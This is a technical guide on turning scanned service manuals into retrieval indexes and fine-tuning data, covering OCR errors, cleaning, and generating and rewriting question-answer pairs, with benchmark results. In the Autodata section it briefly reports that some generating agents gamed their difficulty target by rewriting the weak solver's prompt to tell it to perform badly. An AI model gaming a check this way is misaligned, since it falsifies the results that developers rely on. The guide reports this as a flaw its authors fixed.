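Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested whether models transcribe what is printed. They altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 pages, for example by scrambling the letters inside some words, and asked 15 systems for the text. olmOCR-2 made errors on 4.8% of the scrambled English words, and in 59% of those errors it restored the normal spelling. Tesseract never did this, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, which shows that a language model can avoid it. The alterations also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words from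 0.40% to 2.93%.

Correcting a typo does little harm in a training example, but it matters in a contract or when the text is evidence of what a manual said. In a follow-up test, Qwen3-VL-4B never restored words whose letters had been replaced at random, presumably because they no longer resembled familiar words. A part number may therefore be less likely to be altered than a product name one letter away from an ordinary word. The risk is higher with old scans. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, argues that scores on benchmarks of clean modern pages partly reflect models' knowledge of typical language patterns, which becomes a liability when the print is hard to read.

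### The effect on retrieval and answers

*OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) introduced a benchmark for the effect of OCR errors on retrieval. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) reports that even the best OCR systems often failed to produce a good collection for retrieval. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) tested a RAG system on 570 difficult documents from industrial use, changing only the source of the text. Average answer accuracy was 89.8% with a perfect transcription and 73.5% with OCR output.

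The losses varied by document type. These are the percentage-point changes when text from PaddleOCR-VL, the best of the ten parsers, replaced the perfect transcription. Recall is the share of the needed evidence that the system retrieved.

| Document type | Recall | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting that carries meaning | −10.6 | −41.2 |
| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Tables that continue across pages | −11.1 | −22.0 |
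| Very long or very wide pages | about −22 | −20 to −22 |

The first row includes cases like a contract with "ninety (90)" struck out and "sixty (60)" written in. The OCR output had every character right but omitted the strikethrough, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The answering model couldn't determine which deadline applied and attributed the conflict to a drafting error. The same problem could occur with a manual that has hand-marked corrections.

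Wrong characters reduced answer accuracy less when the extracted text kept its structure. On watermarked pages, the parsers averaged 80.5% OCR accuracy, but answer accuracy averaged 90.2%. The pattern was much the same with other retrievers and chunking methods, so a team can't count on later steps to repair the text. Accuracy fell to 52.9% when GPT-5 received images of the retrieved pages instead of their text. Sun and colleagues chose these documents because they are difficult, so accuracy should fall less on an ordinary set of manuals.

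### Cleaning jobs

**Boilerplate.** A script can strip running heads just by finding lines that recur at the top of most pages. On web pages, a small model like DataOrchestra's can pick out the menus and advertisements. The Allen Institute's benchmark fails an output that contains running heads, while ParseBench-2 includes them in its reference text. In the manufacturer's files, the running head "SERVICE MANUAL K-220 Rev. C" may be the only text on a page that gives the model number and revision, so the script should copy both into fields of the record before it deletes the line.

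Normalisation puts field values into one agreed form. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of turning "7th April 2021" into "20210407" and "1000." into "1000". Rules do this as well as a model when the team can list the formats that occur, but a rule that removes every full stop also turns 1.12 into 112. A model is more useful for irregular entries, or for writing the rule from a sample of them. Neither a rule nor a model can determine whether 03/04/2021 is in March or April without the country of the office that wrote it. Keeping the original value next to the normalised one lets the team reverse such mistakes.

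**Personal data.** Manuals contain little personal data, but old support tickets would contain plenty. Regular expressions can find email addresses and card numbers, but finding names requires a tagger, a small model that labels words as people, places and so on. CuratorKIT uses both and replaces each item with a realistic fake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prefer this to a mask like "[PERSON]" because masks break up the text that a model will later use to write questions. CuratorKIT leaves dates unchanged by default because they matter in contracts.

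If the tagger misses a customer's phone number, the assistant may learn it, or the index may show it to anyone whose question retrieves the ticket. False alarms also do damage. If the tagger mistakes "Allen" in "Allen key" for a person's name and a fake name replaces it, technicians could end up looking for a "Morris key". In a retrieval index, replacing the service hotline with a realistic fake could give users someone else's number, so a visible mask is safer there. A language model could use context to decide whether a doubtful word is a name, but the team should first label a few hundred records by hand and count what the small tagger misses.

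**Credentials.** Many passwords and access keys have a fixed format that a regular expression can match. For others, CuratorKIT measures the randomness of a string by its Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. A string of one repeated character has an entropy of 0, and a long random key has a high entropy. CuratorKIT rejects the whole record instead of blanking out the key, because a model trained on the surrounding text would still learn what leaking a credential looks like. A false alarm, perhaps on a long serial number, removes one record, and CuratorKIT logs the reason. A missed key can do far more harm, and the company has to revoke it. The detector for words like "key" is off by default, which suits manuals full of hex keys.

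CuratorKIT runs these checks before it sends any text to a model that writes examples. But a team that uses a hosted vision-language model to read its scans has already sent every page to another company. For sensitive files, the team should use a parser that runs on its own machines.

### A torque table with one wrong digit

Suppose the K-220 manual has this table, and a vision-language model gets one digit wrong.

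| Bolt | Manual | Transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Cover, M6 | 9 Nm (80 lbf·in) | 9 Nm (80 lbf·in) |
| Intake flange, M8 | 22 Nm (195 lbf·in) | 22 Nm (195 lbf·in) |
| Motor mount, M10 | 45 Nm (398 lbf·in) | 48 Nm (398 lbf·in) |
| Cylinder head, M12 | 78 Nm (690 lbf·in) | 78 Nm (690 lbf·in) |

If a model transcribes 45 Nm as 48 Nm, the result looks plausible and a similarity score for the page hardly changes. If the PDF has a text layer, a short script can compare the numbers in it with those in the transcription. PyMuPDF may scramble the table's structure, but it will still extract the 45, and the script can flag the 48 as missing from the source. The script should count how often each number occurs. If the model had changed 22 to 12, a check that only looked for each transcribed number in the PDF would pass, because "M12" already contains a 12. Counting also catches a dropped row or an invented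 table, but not two values that have been swapped.

Checking the figure against the manual's second unit also reveals that error. One newton metre is about 8.85 pound-force inches, so 48 Nm should appear beside 425, but the page has 398. Many documents repeat figures in some form, just as the shipping document also gave its amount in words.

A scan has no text layer to check the extraction against, so the team needs a second extraction, preferably from a different kind of system, such as Tesseract alongside a vision-language model. Suppose each system misreads one number in 500, and the scanned manuals contain 20,000 numbers. The two would disagree about 80 times, which a person could check in under an hour and a half. If the errors were independent, both systems would misread the same number only once in 250,000. But a smudge can cause both to misread a number, so agreement doesn't prove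 the reading is correct. Reading a second image of the page with the same model can also help. Gemini 3.1 Pro misread a growth figure of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit version of one page, but read it correctly on the other two versions.

The team could ask a language model to settle the disagreements, but the model may choose the worse transcription. Doulcet and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 usually preferred a correct transcription to a faulty one, but when both contained errors, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time. Someone should check any disputed torque value against the manual.

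## Generating instruction and response pairs

Clean text is enough to build an index, but training an assistant also requires example questions with the answers it should give. A language model can write these by imitating a few seed examples, working from source documents, or acting as an agent that tests and revises its own questions.

### From seed instructions

Self-Instruct expanded a small set of handwritten tasks in 2022, and later seed-based methods followed its approach. Evol-Instruct, the method behind the WizardLM data set, has a model rewrite existing instructions to make them harder and more varied. Applied to the compressor, it might turn "How often do I change the K-220's intake filter?" into "A K-220 runs 14 hours a day in a quarry. How many days after a filter change is the next one due?" To answer, a model has to pick the 250-hour interval for dusty sites and divide by 14,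 which gives just under 18 days.

If the model is given only the seeds, though, it has to supply the 250-hour figure itself. Liang and colleagues note in DataPrep-Bench that such data rests on the generating model's existing beliefs, not on outside knowledge. The model might be right about a common compressor, but for the K-220 it would probably write a typical interval, and nothing in the record would show that the figure was a guess.

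The method suits general skills and subjects where answers can be checked without consulting a document. In DataFlow's recent mathematics pipeline, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote new problems based on the existing NuminaMath collection. A verification step then removed ambiguous or contradictory problems, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote step-by-step solutions to the rest. The manufacturer could still put twenty of its support staff's best replies into the prompt as seeds for style, while taking the facts from the manuals.

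### From a manual page to a training record

Suppose the K-220 manual has this passage on page 62:

> 9.2 Condensate. Drain the receiver tank daily, or weekly on units with an automatic drain (built from 2019). Stop the unit and wait until the gauge reads below 0.5 bar before opening valve V3. Milky water means that oil has passed the separator. Replace the separator element (see 9.4).

The pipeline first cuts the manual into chunks. It should keep this section in one chunk, because a cut after "daily" would separate the rule from its exception. The model number stored with the chunk lets the processing model identify which machine "the unit" refers to.

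Next, the processing model decides whether the chunk contains anything worth teaching. A pipeline that skips this step will produce questions about the page numbers in a table of contents. Data-Construction-Skill, a set of written instructions and checks that Liang and colleagues released for coding agents, then has the model list the chunk's definitions, rules, conditions, exceptions and causes. For this chunk, the list contains a draining interval with an exception, a safety condition, and a symptom with its cause and remedy.

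From that list the model writes up to three kinds of question: about a single fact, about a short chain of reasoning, and about a realistic case. It doesn't have to produce all three for every chunk. Each question has to make sense to someone who can't see the page, and each answer should come from the chunk alone. These are five candidates for page 62:

| Question | Answer | Result of the check |
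|---|---|---|
| "How often should I drain the tank on a K-220 built in 2016?" | "Every day. Weekly draining is only for units with an automatic drain, which came in 2019." | keep |
| "The water from my K-220's tank looks milky. What's wrong?" | "Oil has got past the separator, so the separator element needs replacing." | keep |
| "When is it safe to open valve V3 on a K-220?" | "Once the unit is stopped and the gauge reads below 0.5 bar. Wear eye protection." | reject: the page doesn't mention eye protection |
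| "What does section 9.2 recommend for milky water?" | "Replacing the separator element." | reject: the question depends on the document |
| "How do I replace the K-220's separator element?" | "Unscrew the housing and pull the element out." | reject: the procedure is in 9.4 |

The grounding check is a separate call in which a model receives the chunk, the question and the answer, and looks in the chunk for support for each statement in the answer. A hurried reviewer would let through a fluent answer with sensible additions, such as the advice about eye protection. The check should also look for omissions, because if the answer about V3 left out stopping the unit, it would be dangerous even though every statement in it was grounded.

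A script can do part of this work when the answer has to repeat the source exactly. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish-English model trained partly on such tasks. Gemma 4 31B turned openly licensed texts into exercises, such as filling a gap or reordering shuffled paragraphs, whose answers had to appear word for word in the original. The same model then audited each candidate in a separate call. For encyclopedias and book reviews, the team derived tasks from the documents' existing structure. The same could be done with a service manual, because a troubleshooting table already lists symptoms and remedies.

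Checking an answer against its chunk cannot catch errors in the chunk itself. If the parser read "0.5 bar" as "5 bar", an answer of "5 bar" would pass because the chunk supports it.

The surviving pairs go into a JSONL file, which holds one record per line. DataPrep-Bench specifies two fields, "instruction" and "response". The manufacturer should add the chunk's identifier, page and revision, the name of the processing model and the version of the prompt, to be able to find every affected pair when somebody corrects a manual. A record of which chunks are finished lets an interrupted run resume and shows which chapters have produced nothing.

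### An agent that tests its own questions

A question that passes the grounding check can still teach the target model little if the model already answers it perfectly. Microsoft's *Orca-AgentInstruct* had earlier used agents to write prompts and responses from raw sources. Meta's *Autodata* system (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) added a direct test of difficulty.

In Autodata, a main agent directs four model roles. A challenger reads a source document and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric, which is a weighted list of points that a good answer should contain. A weak solver and a strong solver both attempt the question, and a judge scores their answers against the rubric. For questions about computer science papers, the weak solver was Qwen3.5-4B, which was also the target model, and the strong one was Qwen3.5-397B. Each made three attempts. If w and s are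 their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent accepts the question when

s ≥ 0.65, w < 0.5 and s − w ≥ 0.2.

Otherwise it sends the challenger feedback on what went wrong and prompts it for a question from another angle. A question that both solvers fail may be broken or unanswerable, so the strong solver's success is useful evidence that the question is sound, though not proof, because the strong solver and the judge can make the same mistake.

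The two models scored almost the same on questions from ordinary prompting, averaging 0.677 and 0.696. On questions from the loop, they averaged 0.458 and 0.772. An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds the question was too easy, usually because the challenger had started by asking for a general summary. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 accepted questions, and a final quality check left 1,300.

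Kulikov and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 questions from each method. On a held-out test of ordinary questions, its score rose from 0.630 to 0.727 with ordinary data and to 0.774 with Autodata's. On a test of the harder questions, its score rose from 0.366 to 0.500 with ordinary data and to 0.632 with Autodata's.

Legal questions had the opposite problem. Ordinary prompting produced questions so hard that the weak solver averaged 0.159 and often scored zero on every attempt. The team replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that based its decision on the pattern of scores, and the loop then made the questions easier, raising the weak solver's average to 0.283. On a separate legal reasoning benchmark graded by GPT-5, training on data from ordinary prompting raised the target model's score from 0.280 to 0.377. Training on Autodata's data raised it to 0.441,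 above the 0.404 scored by the much larger strong solver.

Questions that were too hard did harm because of the training method, GRPO. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times and learns from the differences between its answers. An answer with reward rᵢ gets the weight (rᵢ − r̄)/σ, where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If every answer scores zero, no answer is better than another and the model learns nothing from the question.

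Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because the target model learns from a finished response and never has to produce a good one by chance. Autodata's training experiments all used reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether its questions would help as much with supervised fine-tuning. Its gains were also much smaller in mathematics and physics. On an outside benchmark, accuracy rose from 50.43% to 51.10% with the existing synthetic problems and to 51.47% with new ones from the loop. On a sample of the new problems, about half of the answers that went from wrong to right changed because the trained model no longer ran out of space before finishing.

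An agent with a numerical target may also find a shortcut to it. Some of Autodata's agents rewrote the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, until the team restricted what they could change. Some of the generated questions also depended too heavily on particular experimental figures from a paper, and the manufacturer could easily make the same mistake. If neither solver can see the manual, the weak one will fail a question about an obscure torque value, but the difference in results will reflect what the models happen to remember about compressors. Both should receive the passage, so that the test measures whether they can apply it.

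The team also used a second loop to rewrite the agent's instructions, keeping a change only if it scored better on held-out papers. Over 233 attempts, the share of questions that met a somewhat looser set of thresholds rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. The new instructions told the challenger to reject questions that a solver could answer without reading the paper, and to keep the paper's solution out of the background it supplied. They also removed penalty points from the rubrics, which had often wrongly lowered the strong solver's score.

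### What DataFlow's pipelines achieved

The best-known claim for generated pairs is that fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from DataFlow produces better models than fine-tuning on a million from Infinity-Instruct, a general-purpose instruction set. Liang and colleagues combined 3,000 mathematics examples, 2,000 coding examples and 5,000 general instructions, and used them to fine-tune two base models with 7 billion parameters each. The table gives the models' average benchmark scores.

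| Training data | Qwen2: maths | Qwen2: code | Qwen2: knowledge | Qwen2.5: maths | Qwen2.5: code | Qwen2.5: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 66.3 | 76.2 | 37.1 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Infinity-Instruct, 10,000 | 29.0 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 22.6 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Infinity-Instruct, 1 million | 27.9 | 68.2 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 78.0 | 75.8 |
| DataFlow, 10,000 | 32.4 | 66.2 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 78.6 | 76.2 |
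| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 34.0 | 69.6 | 76.0 | 49.8 | 80.6 | 75.7 |

The claim is true of mathematics. In knowledge the differences are negligible, and in code, training on the million examples gives a score two points higher on Qwen2 but 0.6 lower on Qwen2.5. Infinity-Instruct was also a weak baseline for maths on Qwen2.5, where training on it lowered the score below that of the untouched model. DataFlow's gain of 9.6 points over the untouched model is more impressive than its lead over Infinity-Instruct. But DataFlow generated its maths examples from seeds in the MATH data set, which is also one of the seven maths benchmarks, and the examples contained worked solutions. Nobody tested the same mixture with 3,000 worked solutions from another source.

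DataFlow's advantage is smaller against other sets of worked solutions. After two epochs on 10,000 examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 55.7 across eight benchmarks with DataFlow's data, 54.2 with Open-R1's and 54.0 with Synthetic-1's. The whole lead comes from one benchmark, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, where training on Open-R1's or Synthetic-1's data halved the model's score and training on DataFlow's left it unchanged. Without that benchmark, DataFlow has the lowest average, at 57.5, compared with 58.9 for Open-R1 and 58.2 for Synthetic-1.

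Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 71.6 on seven tests of writing database queries when trained on about 90,000 DataFlow examples, and 70.0 when trained on 2.5 million from SynSQL. The difference again comes from one benchmark, EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital records, where DataFlow's data scored 56.1 and SynSQL's 34.9. DataFlow had used EHRSQL's training queries among its seeds. On the other six tests, SynSQL's data led by an average of 1.6 points, though DataFlow's came close with a twenty-eighth of the examples, which is still a good result. The EHRSQL score is odd, because a random 50,000 of the same DataFlow examples scored only 27.8.

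The experiment closest to the manufacturer's project used 140 million tokens of medical textbooks, articles and clinical guidelines. DataFlow's pipeline cleaned and split the texts, then generated and checked question-answer pairs. After five epochs of fine-tuning on these pairs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 53.4% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 36.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 43.3% with retrieval. The gains on two other medical benchmarks were similar. The retrieval system was a weak baseline, since it cut the model's accuracy on one of those two benchmarks from 48.3% to 17.6%, and the experiment did not compare the pairs with other fine-tuning data.

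Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *DataEvolver*, which compares DataFlow with their own system. They fine-tuned three models on either 1,000 or 5,000 examples and tested them on seven benchmarks. Models trained on DataFlow's version of the data beat those trained on the original in 41 of the 42 comparisons, by 8.3 points on average. DataEvolver's version scored about two points higher than DataFlow's. However, both pipelines reworked existing training sets for the benchmarks and did not start from books.

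### The same books for every method

DataPrep-Bench (July 2026) tests methods for constructing training data and, in a separate track, scores that predict a data set's value before training. In the construction track, every method starts from the same raw material: open textbooks for finance, law, medicine and most of science; Chinese university textbooks and competition problems for maths; and 150 MB of web pages for general text.

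Liang and colleagues compared twelve generators. Two were DataFlow's standard pipeline and DataFlow-Skill, in which GPT-4o chooses or writes the operators. Three were models given a book, cut to fit if necessary, and a one-line request for question-answer pairs. Six were agents that worked through the files with a longer prompt. The last was an agent with Data-Construction-Skill.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on each generated set together with Dolly-15k, a human-written collection of general instructions. The baseline was the same model trained on Dolly-15k alone. They trained a separate model for each domain, so the general-text score comes from a model trained on pairs from web pages, and the finance score from one trained on pairs from finance books.

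| Target model and domain | Dolly-15k alone | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 | Generators above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, maths | 23.6 | 17.8 | 25.5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5, general | 77.7 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5, finance | 57.8 | 41.9 | 64.8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, law | 74.5 | 56.5 | 77.2 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5, medicine | 36.3 | 29.1 | 43.8 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, science | 27.9 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 0 |
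| Llama-3.1, maths | 11.7 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1, general | 67.1 | 47.4 | 52.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1, finance | 15.1 | 27.4 | 36.5 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1, law | 69.5 | 69.8 | 76.4 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1, medicine | 20.4 | 29.9 | 36.1 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1, science | 13.2 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 0 |

The generated data lowered the score in 84 of the 144 cases, raised it in 58 and left it unchanged in two. On Llama, data from each of the twelve generators raised scores in finance, law and medicine but lowered them in maths, science and general text, where the MMLU-Redux score fell from 67.1 to about 50.

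The choice of generator mattered more on Qwen. In finance, DataFlow-Skill reached 64.8 and an agent running GPT-5.3-codex reached 59.3, but the other ten generators fell below the baseline of adding no data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.4 when it wrote the pairs directly and 41.9 as an agent, so a strong model with a plain prompt does not always produce good training data. The better instructions in Data-Construction-Skill raised the same Claude model's score to 55.5, still slightly below the baseline.

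No method was best in every domain on both target models. DataFlow-Skill had the best finance scores on both models but the worst science score on Llama. Its finance score on Llama was 36.5, compared with 34.2 for Liang and colleagues' own Data-Construction-Skill, although they credit theirs with the largest gain. On Qwen, agents ranked in the top three places in both maths and medicine. Three agents that did well in medicine, running Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2, also lowered the law score from 74.5 to about 57.

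### Why the results differ

DataFlow's own experiments nearly always favour it, while in DataPrep-Bench the same family of pipelines often makes results worse. Several explanations are plausible, but neither project ran an experiment to isolate any of them.

DataFlow's experiments mostly compare its data with other data, or with no fine-tuning. DataPrep-Bench tests whether adding the data is better than leaving it out, which is the question a team faces. The strength of the baseline may also matter, since Llama started at 15.1 in finance and had much more room to improve than Qwen, which started at 57.8. Even Llama's best result, 36.5, is below Qwen's worst. But Llama was just as weak in maths and science, and there every generator made it worse, so a weak baseline can't be the whole explanation. DataPrep-Bench also has no results for models without fine-tuning. In DataFlow's tests, Qwen2.5-7B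 without fine-tuning averaged 37.1 on much the same maths benchmarks where the Dolly-trained version scored 23.6. The test settings may differ, but training on Dolly-15k may account for some of the gap.

The format of the answers is the explanation with the best indirect support. PIQA, one of the science benchmarks, offers two options per question, and MMLU-STEM offers four, so guessing would score about 50 and 25. After training on DataFlow-Skill's science pairs, Llama scored 4.8 and 5.6. A model that had lost its scientific knowledge should still score about as well as guessing. Llama most likely stopped giving answers that could be scored as a choice, even though the team used a judge to credit correct answers in unexpected wording.

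The same effect could produce gains. On CPA-KQA, a multiple-choice accounting test, Llama scored 12.6 with Dolly-15k alone and between 21.9 and 36.2 with the generated sets. If the questions have four options, random guessing would score about 25, so much of that rise may only reflect the model learning to pick an option. Liang and colleagues suggest that some agents did well in medicine and law because their long, case-style answers suited the benchmarks. They could have tested this by rewriting one set of pairs into several formats, but didn't.

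**Data set size.** The team deliberately let each generator decide how much to write, and the finance sets ranged from 249 to 111,774 pairs. Dolly-15k therefore made up 98% of the training data in one case and 12% in another. In science on Llama, the four lowest scores all came from sets of more than 50,000 pairs, while the five sets under 20,000 did less damage. Large sets did better in finance, but the codex agent's 249 pairs doubled Llama's score from 15.1 to 30.3, which is 71% of the largest gain, even though so few pairs can't cover much of a finance textbook. DataFlow did vary the size of its coding set, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average only from 45.4 to 46.2.

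DataFlow's strongest maths results come from problems with long worked solutions. The one-line prompt in DataPrep-Bench specifies only questions and answers, and training on answers without reasoning may teach a model to skip the reasoning. Pairs generated from textbooks can also contain facts that are new to the target model. Fine-tuning on such facts may encourage the model to invent others, but DataPrep-Bench tested neither this nor the effect of leaving out reasoning.

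Nine of the benchmark's fourteen authors also worked on DataFlow. This is a reason for caution about DataFlow-Skill's win in finance, but it can't explain the failures, which the team had no incentive to find. Deng and colleagues, who aren't connected with DataFlow, also found that its pipelines help when they rework existing training sets. Making good examples from books seems harder, and the manufacturer's manuals are much closer to books than to training sets.

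At three pairs a page, the 400 manuals would yield 72,000 pairs, nearly five times as many as Dolly-15k contains. The company should start with a few hundred pairs, train the target model with and without them, and then repeat the test with several thousand. It should word the test questions the way technicians do and read the answers that fail, because a wrong torque value needs a different fix from a correct value in an unexpected format.

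## Rewriting existing examples

The manufacturer also has years of support tickets, in which technicians ask real questions and busy staff answer them badly. Generated questions only imitate real ones, so discarding a ticket because of its poor answer would waste a good source of questions. A rewriting operator can keep the question and repair the answer. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues audited 1,001,551 English conversations from OpenHermes, a public instruction set, when preparing the data for Mimir. They kept 46.0% unchanged, replaced flawed answers in 45.7% and discarded 8.3%, whereas a filter alone would have removed 54%.

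### Critique, then revise

Anthropic used this approach in Constitutional AI, which it described in December 2022. In the supervised stage, a model answered requests chosen to provoke harmful replies. It was then prompted to criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite the answer, sometimes several times. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the final versions.

The same two prompts can correct factual errors if the principle is about the source. Given the rule "include every condition that the passage attaches to a figure", the model might note that "500h" leaves out the 250-hour interval for dusty sites, and then add it. A reviewer can also read the written criticism to see why the text changed. But a model told to find a fault will usually find one, so the prompt should allow it to say that nothing needs changing. The Mimir audit includes that option and also checks each new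 answer against the original conversation, to catch repairs that no longer answer what the user asked.

### Rebuilding low-scoring examples

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, built new examples from poor ones. They used GPT-4o-mini to score 300,932 examples from five public instruction datasets, and adjusted doubtful scores by looking at similar examples. They then selected 123,786 examples that scored 0 to 2 out of 5, leaving out code, tables and other text that depends on its layout.

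GPT-4o-mini merged these examples, mostly in pairs. It first listed the key terms of both and judged how closely related their topics were, which determined three merging strategies to try. A separate call then checked each draft for missing key terms or context, an unclear question, or the lack of a direct answer. Fixed rules turned each combination of failures into a repair instruction for the next attempt, up to three attempts in total. A second cycle revised only the answer. The process produced 54,888 examples at about half a cent each.

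The table gives average benchmark scores after fine-tuning. AlpaGasus keeps examples that a language model rates highly, while DEITA selects for a combination of complexity, quality and diversity. AlpaGasus, DEITA and random selection all drew from the low-scoring pool.

| Training data | Examples | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low-scoring examples | 123,786 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 65.2 |
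| Random selection | 54,888 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 66.9 |
| AlpaGasus | 54,888 | 48.8 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| DEITA | 54,888 | 44.8 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| Rewriting examples one at a time | 54,888 | 46.1 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| Rule-guided reconstruction | 54,888 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 69.3 |
| All high-scoring examples | 131,247 | 50.3 | 56.0 | 68.0 |

Random selection beat the full low-scoring set on all three models, so some of the apparent gain from reconstruction may come from using fewer poor examples. Reconstruction beat random selection, the fairer baseline, by 2.4 to 3.9 points. Most of the baselines were run only once. On Llama, selecting examples by answer length scored 57.0, almost the same as reconstruction.

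Rewriting examples one at a time did worse than random selection on every model, so the elaborate checking seems to matter. But merging also changes the mix of tasks, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The reconstructed examples were also less reliable than the scores suggest. In a manual audit of 30, the question was clear in 28, but the answer was faithful and consistent in only 18, and 14 passed all five criteria. Separately from the audit, the team describes a case in which GPT-4o-mini merged a description of La Paz with a question about whether chives look like grass, and invented a botany conference to connect them. Such errors barely lower scores on general benchmarks. But if a merged ticket gave the K-220 another compressor's service interval, following it could damage a machine, so the manufacturer should repair tickets one at a time, with the passage from the manual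 in the prompt.

### Repairs guided by the target model

Middo, a system from Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025), uses the target model to find the examples that need work. It fine-tunes the model for one epoch and then collects three signals:

- If the loss (the model's prediction error) on an example is high both before and after training, the example is probably too hard, and GPT-4o-mini simplifies it.
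- If an example has no close neighbours in the model's embeddings, its topic is thinly covered, and GPT-4o-mini writes more examples like it.
- The target model grades every example for clarity, completeness and factuality, and GPT-4o-mini rewrites those with low grades.

Each signal selects about 5% of the data in the first round. The base model then trains on the revised set, and the cycle repeats.

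Llama-3.1-8B's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 32.5 to 39.6 over three rounds on Alpaca. About 1.4 of those 7.1 points come from GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, where the score rose from 5.6 to 16.7. Both GPQA scores are below the 25 expected from guessing, so that part of the gain probably reflects the format of the answers.

A simpler treatment, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to all the Alpaca instructions, did better. The average reached 40.8 without any loop, although the MMLU score fell from 47.5 to 32.8. Running Middo on these new answers added at most 2.2 points, and on Mistral-7B three rounds lowered the average from 34.6 to 32.9. Much of the benefit on Alpaca therefore seems to come from replacing an older model's answers.

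This success is hard to reconcile with the poor results of rewriting examples one at a time in the previous experiment. The results may differ because GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the original instructions in this experiment, but rewrote the examples themselves in the previous one. The training settings also differed.

Middo has the advantage of changing far fewer examples. Training only on the 8,800 examples it had rewritten or added gave an average of 42.6, three points higher than training on them together with the rest of Alpaca. The manufacturer would need to use the loss signal carefully, because no model could guess an exact torque value, and an operator that "simplifies" an example containing one may remove the only fact worth teaching.

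### Answers in the target model's own words

Fine-tuning can damage skills unrelated to the new data. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the gap between the training answers and what the target model would have written. It proposes self-distillation, in which the target model receives each instruction with its reference answer, uses that answer as a guide to write its own, and then trains on its own version.

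Fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of each token in the answer, so the gradient on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. If a ticket says "crack V3 once she's under half a bar", the model has to learn the pressure limit, but the unusual phrasing also produces large gradients, which change weights that serve other tasks. A restated answer keeps the limit but expresses it in words to which the model already gives a high probability.

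Yang, Pang and colleagues tested this by mixing original and restated answers. As the share of restated answers rose, the weights changed less and the model kept more of its other abilities. *MixSD* (2026) supports the general idea but finds that the size of the change correlates with forgetting much less strongly than a measure that emphasizes changes in the parameters most important to the model's existing predictions.

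*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retested the 2024 method on three small models. The table compares abilities that each model had before fine-tuning. The *MixSD* rows come from its version with pure restating, in which the model had to learn facts about invented entities.

| Source | Target model | Ability tested | Before | Original answers | Restated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, trained on tool calls | maths | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
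| Yang, Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, trained on maths | general helpfulness | 66.0 | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| Li and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B | general questions | 68.0 | 61.5 | 60.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | general questions | 46.0 | 36.8 | 36.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Phi-4-mini | general questions | 52.5 | 31.5 | 33.6 |
| *MixSD* | Qwen3-1.7B | five benchmarks | 56.5 | 14.3 | 8.6 |
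| *MixSD* | Qwen3-4B | five benchmarks | 82.6 | 43.2 | 76.4 |
| *MixSD* | Qwen3-8B | five benchmarks | 72.2 | 46.1 | 66.7 |

Restating the answers slightly improved the score on tool calls, from 34.8 to 36.6. It prevented only part of the decline in safety. After training on maths, the share of safe responses to jailbreak attempts fell from 88.9% to 54.8% with the original answers and to 65.6% with restated ones.

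The retest showed no consistent benefit. Language models had already written its question-answer pairs, so there may have been little awkward phrasing to remove. The method might help more with tickets that people typed in a hurry. Restating also made the damage to Qwen3-1.7B worse.

*MixSD*'s full method restates the answer but takes some tokens from what the model would have written without seeing the fact. When half the tokens came from there, the smallest model kept a score of 40.3 and still recalled 97% of the new facts. When 70% of the tokens did, recall fell to 71%. This is risky for a manual, because a token drawn without the fact may be a torque value.

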